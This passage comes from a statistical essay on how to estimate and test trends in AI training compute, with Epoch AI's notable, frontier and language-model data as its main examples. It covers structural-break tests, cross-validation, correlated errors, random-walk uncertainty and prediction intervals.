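Every rule also depends on which models have a compute estimate. According to Epoch AI's documentation, 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database (38%) have one. Missing estimates widen the interval around the slope, and they can also bias the slope if they are more common for some model sizes or years than for others. That is likely here, because commercial laboratories publish less about their models than universities do.

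The end of the table suggests that secrecy mainly hides large recent systems, which would make the trend for all notable models look too slow. The last eight entries, from July to September 2025, are Grok 4 and seven models with between $5 \times 10^{23}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Anyone can download most of the seven. These include two from OpenAI, but the table doesn't include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the same period.

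For the running top ten, it is harder to predict whether undisclosed models would raise or lower the growth rate. By September 2025, a new model needs just over $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to qualify. The line through the 116 earlier models, extended to that date, reaches about $2 \times 10^{26}$. An undisclosed model with $10^{26}$ FLOP would therefore join the list and pull the line down, while one with $10^{27}$ would pull it up. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that undisclosed large models might explain the slow growth they found between 2016 and 2022. That explanation looks weaker for 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4, so the best-known missing models may not have used record amounts of compute.

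Analysts can fill some gaps with estimates, but these can introduce a bias too. Epoch AI labels its entries as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, and some of the least certain ones rely on leaks, partial details of the hardware or benchmark scores. Developers keep getting better results from the same compute. An estimate based on benchmark scores that doesn't allow for this will be too high for recent models, which would make the fitted line too steep.

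Subjective selection probably also raises the estimated growth rate, since people tend to remember the large recent models. Sevilla and colleagues argued instead that including more of these models would lengthen the doubling time, presumably because compute grew slowly within their large-scale group. But these models also used far more compute than the others and appear only from late 2015, and high points near the end of a period make the fitted line steeper. The two effects seem to cancel in their data, because the doubling time for 2010 to 2022 is 5.6 months with or without the 21 large-scale models. The bias could be larger in later data, where commercial models make up more of the list.

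The gaps are worst for the most recent year. The table of notable models has none from 2026, so estimates of frontier growth that year have to come mainly from extending earlier years. The first figures published may also be atypical. A company proud of its computing clusters has a reason to publish an unusually large number, which would make growth look too fast. If the early figures come mostly from smaller models that anyone can download, growth will look too slow.

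## How to tell whether the growth rate has changed

A single growth rate for 2010 to 2024 is a good basis for a forecast only if growth was roughly constant. If growth slowed in 2018, the average for the whole period is too high for the years that follow, even if its uncertainty interval is narrow. In 2024, Epoch AI looked for such changes and found no clear change for notable models, a slowdown around 2018 for frontier models, and another around 2020 for the largest language models. The evidence for the two slowdowns is fairly strong, but the estimated growth rate after them depends a lot on which kind of change the analyst allows.

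### Four possible trends

The simplest candidate is one straight line on the logarithmic scale. The second is a line with a kink:

$$\log_{10} C = a + b\,t + c\,(t-\tau)_+ + \text{error}$$

Here $\tau$ is the break point, and $(t-\tau)_+$ is the number of years since the break point, or zero before it. The slope is $b$ before the break and $b + c$ after it, and the two parts meet at $\tau$. Epoch AI calls this model "discrete acceleration", even when $c$ is negative and growth slows.

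The third candidate also adds a constant to its prediction for every system after $\tau$, so the level can jump when the slope changes. This is the same as fitting separate lines before and after $\tau$. It would suit a field in which developers suddenly spent ten times as much on training, and compute then grew at a new rate.

In the fourth candidate, hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising. A common form is

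$$\log_{10} C = a - k\,\log_{10}(t^* - t) + \text{error}$$

The growth rate doubles each time the remaining time until $t^*$ halves, and the formula gives infinite compute at $t^*$. The model is useful even if you don't believe in that date, because fitting it to the data tests whether growth has been speeding up smoothly. Epoch AI considered this model because compute grew much faster after 2010 than before.

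### Comparing the fits

A kinked line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting $c$ to zero turns it into a straight line. A fair comparison has to charge for the extra flexibility. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) does this with a penalty for each parameter. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every model, it is

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{SSR}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

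where $SSR$ is the sum of squared residuals, $n$ the number of systems and $k$ the number of parameters. The model with the lowest score wins. With 333 systems, each parameter costs $\ln 333 \approx 5.8$ points. A kink adds two parameters (the change of slope and the date), so it must reduce the squared residuals by about 3.4% to pay for itself. On the scale given by Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a difference of less than 2 points is insignificant, 2 to 5 is weak evidence and 5 to 10 is strong.

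Ten-fold cross-validation is another way to check the fit. The analyst divides the systems into ten groups, fits the model to nine of them, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been predicted once. A model that has merely fitted noise will predict the left-out systems badly. But if the groups are random, most left-out systems date from between systems used to fit the model, so the test is a poor measure of how well the model forecasts.

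The analyst finds the break point by fitting the model at every candidate date and keeping the date with the best score. Epoch AI required at least ten data points on each side. It then repeated the fits on 1,000 bootstrap resamples to get an interval for the break point and the share of resamples in which each model scored better than the straight line.

That share is not the probability that the trend changed. The resamples come from the observed systems, so if the trend in those systems bends by chance, most resamples will show the bend too. A proper test has to estimate how often data with no real change in growth rate would show a bend at least as large.

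### Why a searched date needs a stricter test

The standard test compares the squared residuals of the two fits:

$$LR = n \ln\!\left(\frac{SSR_{\text{straight}}}{SSR_{\text{break}}}\right)$$

If only the slope may change and the analyst fixed the date before seeing the data, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time when there is no real change. But an analyst who tries every date and keeps the best one is picking the largest of many statistics, which exceeds 3.84 far more often. Choosing the date by looking at a graph causes the same problem, because the analyst has already compared many dates by eye.

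The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how large the maximum tends to be when nothing has changed, which is the basis of the supremum test. The corrected table in Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives these 5% critical values:

| How the analyst chose the date | One parameter may change | Two parameters may change |
|---|---|---|
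| Fixed at the midpoint | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Best date in the middle 70% of the data | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Best date in the middle 90% of the data | 9.71 | 12.80 |

The first row differs slightly from the theoretical 3.84 and 5.99 because Andrews simulated the values. A statistic of 8.68 has a p-value of 0.003 in an ordinary test, but after a search over the middle 70% of the data, the correct p-value is 0.05. The search has the same effect here as running about 16 independent tests and reporting the smallest p-value.

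Even these values can be too lenient. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested for a break in a model of US GDP growth from 1960 to 2011, allowing seven parameters to change, and got a statistic of 27. Andrews's values give a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then kept the explanatory variables, replaced the outcomes with random noise that had no break, and repeated the whole search many times. More than a tenth of these simulated series produced a statistic at least as large, so the p-value rose to 0.106 and the break was no longer significant.

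Andrews's theory assumes that the explanatory variables keep the same distribution over time. In a compute trend, the explanatory variable is the date, which only goes up, so the table is a rough guide. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) identifies uneven scatter as another problem, which could easily affect lists whose mix of small academic and large commercial models has changed. For compute data, a simulation like Hansen's that keeps the real dates and pattern of scatter would be better than any printed table.

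### Notable models

Epoch AI found that no alternative was robustly better than one straight line for the 333 notable models. The line had a cross-validation error of 3.27, and a positive difference in the table means that the alternative scored worse than the line.

| Model | BIC difference | Share of resamples preferring it | Cross-validation error | Later growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
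| Kink | +6.2 | 42% | 3.27 | 5.6× (3.9× to 107,494×) |
| Jump | +9.5 | 46% | 3.28 | 4.6× (2.4× to 162,000,000×) |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | 24% | 3.24 | – |

The upper ends of these intervals come from resamples in which the search put the break near the end of the data. In a kinked model, the earlier systems largely fix the height of the line at the break, so the later systems only have to determine its slope from there. For $n$ evenly spaced systems over the last $T$ years, the standard error of that slope is about

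$$SE \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i - \tau)^2}} \approx \frac{1.73\,s}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

This is half the standard error of a free line through the same systems. But the rule of ten data points allows a very small $T$. At about 43 notable models a year, ten models cover only 12 weeks. With a scatter of 1.8 OOM, the standard error is 4.2 OOM per year. An upward error of that size would make true growth of 4× a year look like more than 60,000×.

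Growth of 107,494× a year is less strange when it lasts only 12 weeks, because it then amounts to a 15-fold rise. A typical notable model lies about 60-fold above or below the trend line, so a few large models in the last weeks can produce such a rise by chance. The jump model gives an even higher figure because its last segment doesn't have to join the one before it. The interval for the break point in the kinked model runs from November 2013 to October 2023, nearly the whole window, so the search found no stable date either.

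Hansen recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of the data when searching for a change. That would require 50 models in the last segment, or about 14 months of data, and would cut the standard error to roughly 0.4 OOM per year, but the test could not find a change in the most recent year.

The BIC differences overstate the case for one straight line. Epoch AI also published ordinary p-values, which match its BIC scores only if it counted three extra parameters for the kink and four for the jump, one more than each model adds. With the usual count, the straight line beats the kink by only 0.4 points. By the same arithmetic, the kink's test statistic is 11.2, which is above Andrews's 5% critical value for a search over the middle 90% of the data but below his 1% value of 13.17. These critical values are probably strict for a kink, because moving a kink by a few weeks barely changes the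 line, so the search has less freedom to fit the data.

There is some evidence that growth for notable models sped up around the end of 2018. A fit that stops in June 2020 also suggests this, with growth of 3.2× a year (2.7× to 3.8×), compared with 4.1× for the whole window. However, the acceleration may come from the list containing fewer small academic models in later years, rather than from faster growth in the field. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

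### The frontier slowdown around 2018

For frontier models, every resample preferred a kink or a jump to a straight line. Hyperbolic growth did far worse than the straight line, by 37 to 39 points. The results for the two better models depend on whether the list includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero:

| Go programs | Model | BIC difference | Break point (90% interval) | Later growth per year (90% interval) | Cross-validation error (straight line) |
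|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Kink | −37.9 | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 – Jan 2018) | 3.3× (2.8×–4.1×) | 0.63 (0.74) |
| Included | Jump | −44.2 | Jun 2018 (Dec 2016 – Apr 2019) | 4.4× (3.7×–5.3×) | 0.60 (0.74) |
| Excluded | Kink | −20.9 | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 – Aug 2019) | 4.2× (3.6×–4.9×) | 0.51 (0.53) |
| Excluded | Jump | −19.2 | Aug 2018 (Sep 2014 – Jun 2020) | 4.8× (3.8×–6.0×) | 0.54 (0.53) |

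Searching for the kink's date can't explain score differences this large. The scores imply a test statistic for the kink of about 51 with the Go programs and 35 without them, while Andrews's 1% critical value for a search over the middle 80% of the data is 12.6. Dependence between models and uneven scatter could inflate these statistics, but probably not by enough to bring the true values below 12.6.

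Cross-validation gives weaker evidence of a change. Without the Go programs, the kink lowers the error by only 4%, and the jump predicts left-out models slightly worse than a straight line does. Epoch AI treated a similar conflict differently for Google DeepMind's largest models. For those models, the jump's BIC was 34 points better, but the straight line had the lower cross-validation error, and Epoch AI kept the straight line. By the same standard, the jump without the Go programs would fail and the kink would barely pass.

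The growth rate after the break is also uncertain. Over five years, growth of 4.8× a year gives 6.5 times as much compute as growth of 3.3× a year. Without the Go programs, the kinked model scores only 1.7 points better than the jump model, which is too little to choose between 4.2× and 4.8×. In the kinked model, growth slowed and stayed slower, whereas in the jump model the largest runs probably fell back once and then grew almost as fast as the average for the whole window.

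The selection rule may exaggerate the slowdown, because the small early models in the running top ten make the trend line rise too fast until 2018. Epoch AI found that a break was preferred in every resample for each list from the top five to the top twenty, but all those lists start at the same low level of compute.

Lohn's analysis is a useful check because it selects models by a different rule. Epoch AI describes the rule as keeping models within 10% of the previous record, but Lohn's text says that it keeps models with at least 10% as much compute as the record holder, which is a much broader group. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which used about three quarters as much compute as the record holder, qualifies only under Lohn's version. That version still excludes very small models once a large one has set the record. Lohn's analysis also favours a kinked line over a straight one, by 32 BIC points,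 with slower growth after about 2017.

Lohn adds that, by a related score, there is a one in fifty million chance that the straight line is better. This overstates the evidence against the straight line, because the calculation compares only two particular models, assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed, and leaves out other explanations such as a biased list. Lohn also used Epoch AI's database, so any errors in its compute estimates affect both results.

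Lohn also argues from the gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models, which grew from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Longer gaps alone don't show slower growth, because the increase in compute from one model to the next can also get larger. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came 34 months later, which works out to growth of 4.5× a year. This is well below the pace of the earlier GPT models but within the range of Epoch AI's estimates for the frontier after 2018.

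The evidence from 2022 is mixed. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute for large-scale models grew slowly, which could be noise, and that compute for record-setting models grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

Epoch AI suggests a possible cause of the slowdown. Before 2018, developers were training models that were small for the available hardware, so they could scale up quickly once deep learning proved useful. Beyond about $10^{22}$ FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch AI isn't confident in it, and the trend data alone aren't enough to test it.

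### The language-model slowdown around 2020

The ten largest language models at any time also show a slowdown. A straight line fitted from June 2017 to May 2024 gives growth of 10× a year. Adding a kink in June 2020 improves the BIC by 15 points, and the kinked model is preferred in 98% of resamples. The 90% interval for the date of the kink runs from April 2019 to December 2021. Cross-validation supports the kink more clearly here than for the frontier, with the error falling from 0.51 to 0.42.

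The model with a kink in the trend gives growth of 5.0× a year after the kink (3.1× to 7.3×). The model with a jump at the same date gives 6.7× (3.5× to 9.3×) and scores a negligible 0.6 points better. Epoch AI uses the 5.0× figure in its main text, although it prefers the jump model in its appendix. Its later estimate of 5× a year for top language models since 2020 supports the lower figure.

This slowdown is easier to believe than the one in 2018 because language models caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020 and could not keep growing faster than them after that. For notable language models as a whole, a straight line remains the best model, and a kinked line is better in only 23% of resamples. Allowing a jump puts the break in November 2022 and gives later growth of 71× a year, with an interval from 3.9× to 9,773×. As with notable models, the last segment is too short to support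 an estimate.

### More than one change

A trend can change more than once, and trying every combination of dates becomes slow as the number of changes grows. With 91 systems, there are about 4,000 pairs of dates and more than 120,000 sets of three. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) describes a much faster method. Every possible segment is a run of consecutive systems, and 91 systems have only 4,186 such runs. The method calculates the squared residuals of each run once, then uses them to build up the best combination of dates step by step.

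The number of breaks also needs a test, because each extra break improves the fit. One approach is to find the best single break, split the data there and test each part for another break, using critical values that allow for the search. But according to Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, finding breaks one at a time can give wrong dates when the data follow a linear trend, so searching for all the dates together is safer. The software company Estima says the Bai–Perron method can fit a jump with a new slope but not a kink, where the slope changes without a jump. The method could therefore check Epoch AI's jump models, but the kinked models need a different search.

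None of these methods is good at finding a change near the end of the data, where forecasters most want to find one. Hansen describes a separate test for this case. It measures how far the last few observations depart from the trend, then counts how many earlier stretches of the same length departed at least as much. For the last ten of 91 frontier models, there would be 72 earlier stretches to compare with, but they overlap heavily and contain only about eight separate ones. The test could therefore detect only a very large change.

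### A parallel in METR's task lengths

The same problem appears in estimates of AI capabilities from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. The January 2026 table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for this measure of 196.5 days for data since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. Each period contains the next, so the three figures are not independent evidence that growth is accelerating. The estimate since 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days, and METR gives none for the estimate since 2024, which uses at most ten record-setting models.

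Part of the acceleration comes from the change in tasks. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days (interval 129 to 211), which overlaps heavily with the 162 to 223 days for the whole period. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. Lower values at the start of a window and higher ones at the end make the trend steeper, even when the window stays the same. Many of the models and most of the tasks are the same in both sets, so the new results are a weaker test of the faster trend than new data would be. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* nevertheless treats them as confirmation of that trend, which METR had first suggested from six data points.

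METR also corrected a mistake on 3 March 2026, after it had published these doubling times. A penalty in its model had made the fitted success curves too flat. Removing it lowered the task lengths of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and task length doubled six times between GPT-4o (5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), so the correction would lengthen the doubling time from 88.6 days to roughly 94. That change is too small to remove the apparent acceleration, but it shows that an error mainly affecting the newest models can make growth seem to accelerate more than it did.

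### Separating a real change from a short window

An analyst who suspects a change should first compare windows that don't overlap. The rate since 2024 belongs next to the rate for 2019 to 2023, not next to a rate that already includes 2024. The standard error of the difference between two separate slopes is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

The standard error of the difference between two slopes is always larger than the standard error of either slope. If the difference is well within twice its standard error, the short window probably just gives a noisier estimate of the same rate. Both windows also have to use the same measure and selection rule. Even then, one exceptional year can make the two growth rates differ without a lasting change in growth, as chip sales since 2022 and since 2024 show.

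New data are the best test. An analyst who names a break date now and tests it on later systems does not need the stricter critical values, because the analyst did not choose the date by searching those systems' data. This is difficult with METR's measure, because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

A change in the growth rate of training compute can take years to detect. Suppose that frontier growth drops from 5× to 3× a year, a change of 0.22 OOM per year. About ten models a year enter the running top ten, with a scatter of about 0.7 OOM. An analyst who fits a separate line to the models after the drop would need about 3.6 years of data for an even chance of a statistically significant result. If the line has to meet the earlier trend, as in a kinked model, this falls to about 2.3 years. Both figures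 assume that the earlier trend is known exactly, that the analyst fixed the date of the change in advance, and that developers keep publishing enough to estimate their compute. A slowdown of this size that began in January 2026 would therefore have at best an even chance of being detected by spring 2028.

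## What a reported confidence interval leaves out

New data should seldom move an estimate far outside its old 90% interval. But when two Epoch AI fits that ended in June 2020 were extended by four years, both estimates of compute growth moved outside their earlier intervals. The estimate for notable models rose from 3.2× a year (2.7× to 3.8×) to 4.1×, and the estimate for frontier models fell from 6.9× (5.9× to 8.0×) to 5.3×.

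If the usual assumptions hold, the variance of the change is the variance of the shorter fit minus the variance of the longer one. Both changes are then about 3.4 standard errors, and chance should produce a change that large less than once in a thousand times.

The standard-error formula and the simple bootstrap both assume that systems scatter independently around one true trend line. The two misses suggest that this assumption describes the data poorly. Changes in which systems enter the list may explain part of the problem. But even with a perfect selection rule, the interval would be too narrow if related systems fall on the same side of the line, if the trend shifts over time, or if many compute estimates share an error.

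### Related systems

Suppose a laboratory builds an unusually large cluster and trains five models on it within a year. All five lie above the trend line for the same reason, so the last four add little information about how fast the field is growing.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the residuals of any two systems in a group of $m$, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of each residual. The sum of the residuals has a variance made up of $m$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of their average:

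$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

With independent residuals, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. A list of $n$ systems in groups of $m$ therefore carries as much information as a smaller number of independent systems, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose that Epoch AI's 333 notable models come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3. The denominator is 2.2, so they count as 151 independent models, and the interval should be $\sqrt{2.2}$, or about 1.5, times as wide. The published 3.7× to 4.6× would become 3.5× to 4.9×. Adding more models to the same 67 or so groups can't raise the effective number above the number of groups divided by $\rho$, which here is 222.

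For a slope, this formula applies when the models in a group have nearly the same date, as models trained on one generation of chips often do. A laboratory whose models are spread evenly over the whole window is different, because always using twice as much compute as its rivals would raise the line without changing its slope. But many laboratories appear in only part of the window. xAI's models all come near the end, so anything that makes them unusually large also makes the line steeper.

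An analyst can allow for groups by changing the bootstrap. A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups at random, keeping all the models in a group together. A block bootstrap does the same with stretches of time. For example, the analyst can cut the residuals into two-year blocks, draw blocks at random and add them to the fitted line. Each block has to be longer than the period over which neighbouring models stay similar. Neither Sevilla and colleagues nor Epoch AI mentions grouping in describing their bootstraps.

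These methods need a reasonable number of groups. The nine data-centre records used earlier come from only five sites, and three of the records are from Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle. If an analyst draws five sites at random with replacement, about one resample in ten contains only one or two different sites, and the results are erratic.

Records are also dependent in another way, because they can only rise. Suppose compute isn't growing at all, and each new model's log compute is a random draw from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.8 OOM. The largest of the first 10 models is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of the first 100 is 2.51 above. The record would rise about 55-fold purely because developers had released more models. A line fitted to such records can have a narrow confidence interval around a positive growth rate, even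 though compute isn't growing.

### A trend that wanders

The ordinary regression also assumes that an unusual year doesn't affect later years. If companies double their spending in one year, the regression predicts that compute will return to the old trend line, but the companies may keep the larger clusters and expand from there.

A random walk with drift describes this second possibility. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of the typical model's compute in year $t$:

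$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average growth per year, called the drift, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock affects every later year.

The natural estimate of the drift is the average yearly change. When an analyst adds up the changes, each intermediate year appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first and last years remain:

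$$\hat\mu = \frac{(y_1 - y_0) + (y_2 - y_1) + \dots + (y_T - y_{T-1})}{T} = \frac{y_T - y_0}{T}$$

Over $T$ years, $y$ rises by $\mu T$ plus the sum of the shocks. The error in $\hat\mu$ is therefore the sum of $T$ independent shocks divided by $T$. That sum has variance $TK^2$, so

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{T K^2}}{T} = \frac{K}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The two models therefore give very different advice about collecting data:

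| | Independent scatter around a line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| A shock affects | One system | All later years |
| Standard error falls as | $T^{-1.5}$ | $T^{-0.5}$ |
| Doubling the window cuts the error by | 65% | 29% |
| More systems from the same years | Narrow the interval | Only locate the two ends better |

Fitting an ordinary line to a random walk still gives a reasonable growth rate, with an error at most about 10% larger than that of $\hat\mu$. But the reported standard error is much too small, because the line follows some of the random movement and leaves small residuals. With 14 yearly values, it is only about a quarter of the true standard error.

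The effect on compute estimates depends on $K$, which is hard to measure from data this scattered. Suppose $K$ is 0.2 OOM, so that in two years out of three the typical model's compute grows between 2.6× and 6.6×. Over 14.4 years, this year-to-year variation alone gives a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{14.4} \approx 0.053$ OOM per year. Epoch AI's interval for notable models implies a standard error of 0.030 OOM per year. Combining the two widens the interval from 3.7×–4.6× to about 3.3×–5.2×.

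The best evidence that technological trends wander comes from data on costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer. For each possible past date, they estimated the drift from the six most recent yearly costs available at that date and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

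The forecast errors grew with the horizon about as a random walk predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as a walk with independent shocks would produce. To match them, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that an unusually fast year tends to be followed by another. With that much persistence, the standard error of the drift is about 1.4 times $K/\sqrt{T}$.

This doesn't prove that the series follow a random walk. Most of them are too short for the standard tests, and direct estimates of the persistence were much lower than the value that matched the forecast errors. The team also dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over their full history. A forecaster could not have identified them in advance, so the real risk of error is probably higher.

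Economics provides similar evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Deflating macroeconomics?* (2026) quotes a working paper in which Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West found that random-walk forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead had roughly the right amount of uncertainty for economic series without a stable average.

Training compute probably undergoes both temporary and permanent shocks. DeepMind's huge Go programs of 2017 were a temporary shock, since most of the models that followed were far smaller. The surge in chip purchases in 2023 looks more permanent. Individual models can therefore scatter as an ordinary regression assumes, while the level they scatter around shifts unpredictably. In that case, adding more models to the dataset won't remove the uncertainty.

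My assumed $K$ of 0.2 OOM may even be low.

Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks. The relation Farmer and Lafond fitted would give shocks of about 0.5 OOM for growth of 4.1× a year. This is only weak evidence, because the relation is for costs and even the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, changed more slowly than training compute.

Switching to another forecasting method may not help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)* compared forecasts based on the passage of time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The two methods mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement about a technology is weak evidence that either is right.

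### Random errors in the compute estimates

Sevilla and colleagues chose the random factor of ½ to 2 in their bootstrap because two ways of estimating the same model's compute had differed by about that much in a few papers. On the logarithmic scale, the adjustment is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and +0.30 OOM. A uniform distribution has a standard deviation equal to its width divided by $\sqrt{12}$, so this adds

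$$\frac{0.602}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.17 \text{ OOM}$$

Whether that matters depends on the existing scatter. For notable models it is about 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOM), if Epoch AI measured its prediction error in that unit. The spread of the models' dates supports this reading. With a scatter of 1.8 OOM, 333 models give the published interval if their dates have a standard deviation of about 3.3 years, which is reasonable for a 14-year window with more models towards the end. If the 1.8 were in natural logarithms, the standard deviation would have to be only 1.4 years, far too small for this list.

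Independent errors combine by adding their squares:

| List | Scatter (OOM) | Scatter with 0.17 OOM of extra error |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 1.81 | 1.82 |
| Frontier models without the two Go programs | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Nine data-centre records | 0.05 | 0.18 |

For notable models, the extra noise widens the interval by about half a percent. Even that figure counts the errors twice, because the errors in the original estimates are already part of the scatter around the line.

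The data-centre records, by contrast, lie closer to their fitted line than their stated accuracy should allow. Epoch AI gives an 80% range for the capacities of a factor of 1.3 either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.09 OOM. Its 80% range for the dates is three months either way, which corresponds to 0.10 OOM at the fitted growth rate. Combined in quadrature, these give 0.13 OOM, 2.5 times the observed scatter.

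If the errors were independent and that large, nine points would lie this close to a line less than 1% of the time. The estimates may be more accurate than Epoch AI thinks, or the rule that each record must exceed the last may hide some of the errors. The errors could also be similar across sites, in which case the residuals wouldn't show them.

### Errors that many systems share

Unlike an error common to every system, an error that affects only one era or one laboratory can tilt the line. For evenly spaced systems, an error of $\delta$ OOM in the second half of a window of $T$ years changes the slope by

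$$\frac{1.5\,\delta}{T} \text{ OOM per year}$$

The number of systems doesn't appear in this formula, so a longer list gives no protection.

If analysts overestimate compute by a factor of three in the second half of a 14.4-year window, perhaps because they assume the wrong utilisation for newer chips, the estimated slope rises by 0.05 OOM per year. That is as large as the distance from Epoch AI's estimate for notable models to either end of its 90% interval. The analysts would estimate growth of 4.6× per year when the true figure is 4.1×. In a 2.3-year window, the same mistake adds 0.31 OOM per year and doubles the estimated yearly growth factor.

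Changing what counts as training compute, as in the revised figure for AlphaGo Zero, can have the same effect if the change applies to one period more than another.

A bootstrap can include shared errors if the analyst draws one random factor for a whole group and applies it to every member. Drawing one factor from the same range of ½ to 2 for each half of the window widens the interval for notable models by about 30%, compared with half a percent when each model gets its own factor.

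New Carlisle is a smaller example. Epoch AI estimates most data centres' capacity from their power supply and the efficiency of the company's main chips, so an error in the efficiency figure could affect all three New Carlisle records. If all three are too high by a factor of 1.3, the fitted slope is too steep by 0.027 OOM per year, almost exactly one standard error.

### The range for the next model

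Even a correct interval for the growth rate is not a range for future models. It describes uncertainty about the slope of the line, while individual models can lie far above or below it. A prediction interval covers both. For a new system released at date $t_0$, it is

$$\hat y_0 \pm q\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t_0 - \bar t)^2}{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

Here $\hat y_0$ is the height of the line at that date and $q$ is the multiplier for the confidence level. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new system's own scatter, $1/n$ accounts for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term accounts for uncertainty about its slope. Adding data shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

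For notable models in May 2024, the trend line's estimate of compute is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, at 90% confidence. The next notable model's compute is uncertain by a factor of about 1,000 in either direction. The narrower range is useful for tracking the field as a whole, but estimating the compute of a particular release requires the wider one.

Prediction intervals also assume that data points scatter independently around the trend. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for its data-centre trend runs from about 2.0 to 4.0 million H100-equivalents on 1 July 2027. Yet in the same analysis, Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.1 million from July 2026 and expects no site to have meaningfully more capacity until the second half of 2027. A record capacity still near 1.1 million in July 2027 would be far below the interval. Epoch AI expects a return to the trend by early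 2028, but it projects 3.7 million for Meta's Hyperion site that January, close to the interval's lower end of 3.5 million at that date.

A random walk allows for such long departures. If an analyst estimates the drift from $m$ yearly changes, the variance of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the drift. They are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For shorter forecasts, future shocks matter more, and collecting more past data cannot remove them.

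With $K$ at 0.2 OOM and 14 yearly changes, the typical model's compute five years ahead is uncertain by a factor of about seven in either direction. Compounding Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate of notable models over the same five years gives a factor of only 1.8.

Forecast ranges can be wide even for a technology with a long record, such as solar power. The price of solar modules fell about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, but Farmer and Lafond still gave a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90% prediction interval of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year for solar supply by 2050, which is a factor of 16.

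## How to judge which estimate to trust

Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months multiplies training compute by about 200,000, and a doubling time of 5.7 months multiplies it by about 1,500. Anyone who uses the wrong one of these two rates to forecast training costs, chip demand or electricity use will be off by a factor of about 140.

### A forecast built on the faster rate

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, asked how long OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time could last. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. They extended OpenAI's trend line and priced each run at what Google charged for its TPU chips, assuming that the chips always ran at full speed. On that line, the largest training run would cost as much as:

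| Date | Cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | \$450 million | – |
| October 2022 | \$3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | \$13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | \$450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP |
| June 2026 | More than \$20 trillion | US GDP |

By the end of 2025, a single model would also have needed every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and perhaps already had. They advised governments to invest in researchers' skills as well as computing power.

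They were right that the trend could not last. Their line reaches about $5 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in July 2025, but Grok 4, released that month, used about a thousandth of that. In Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

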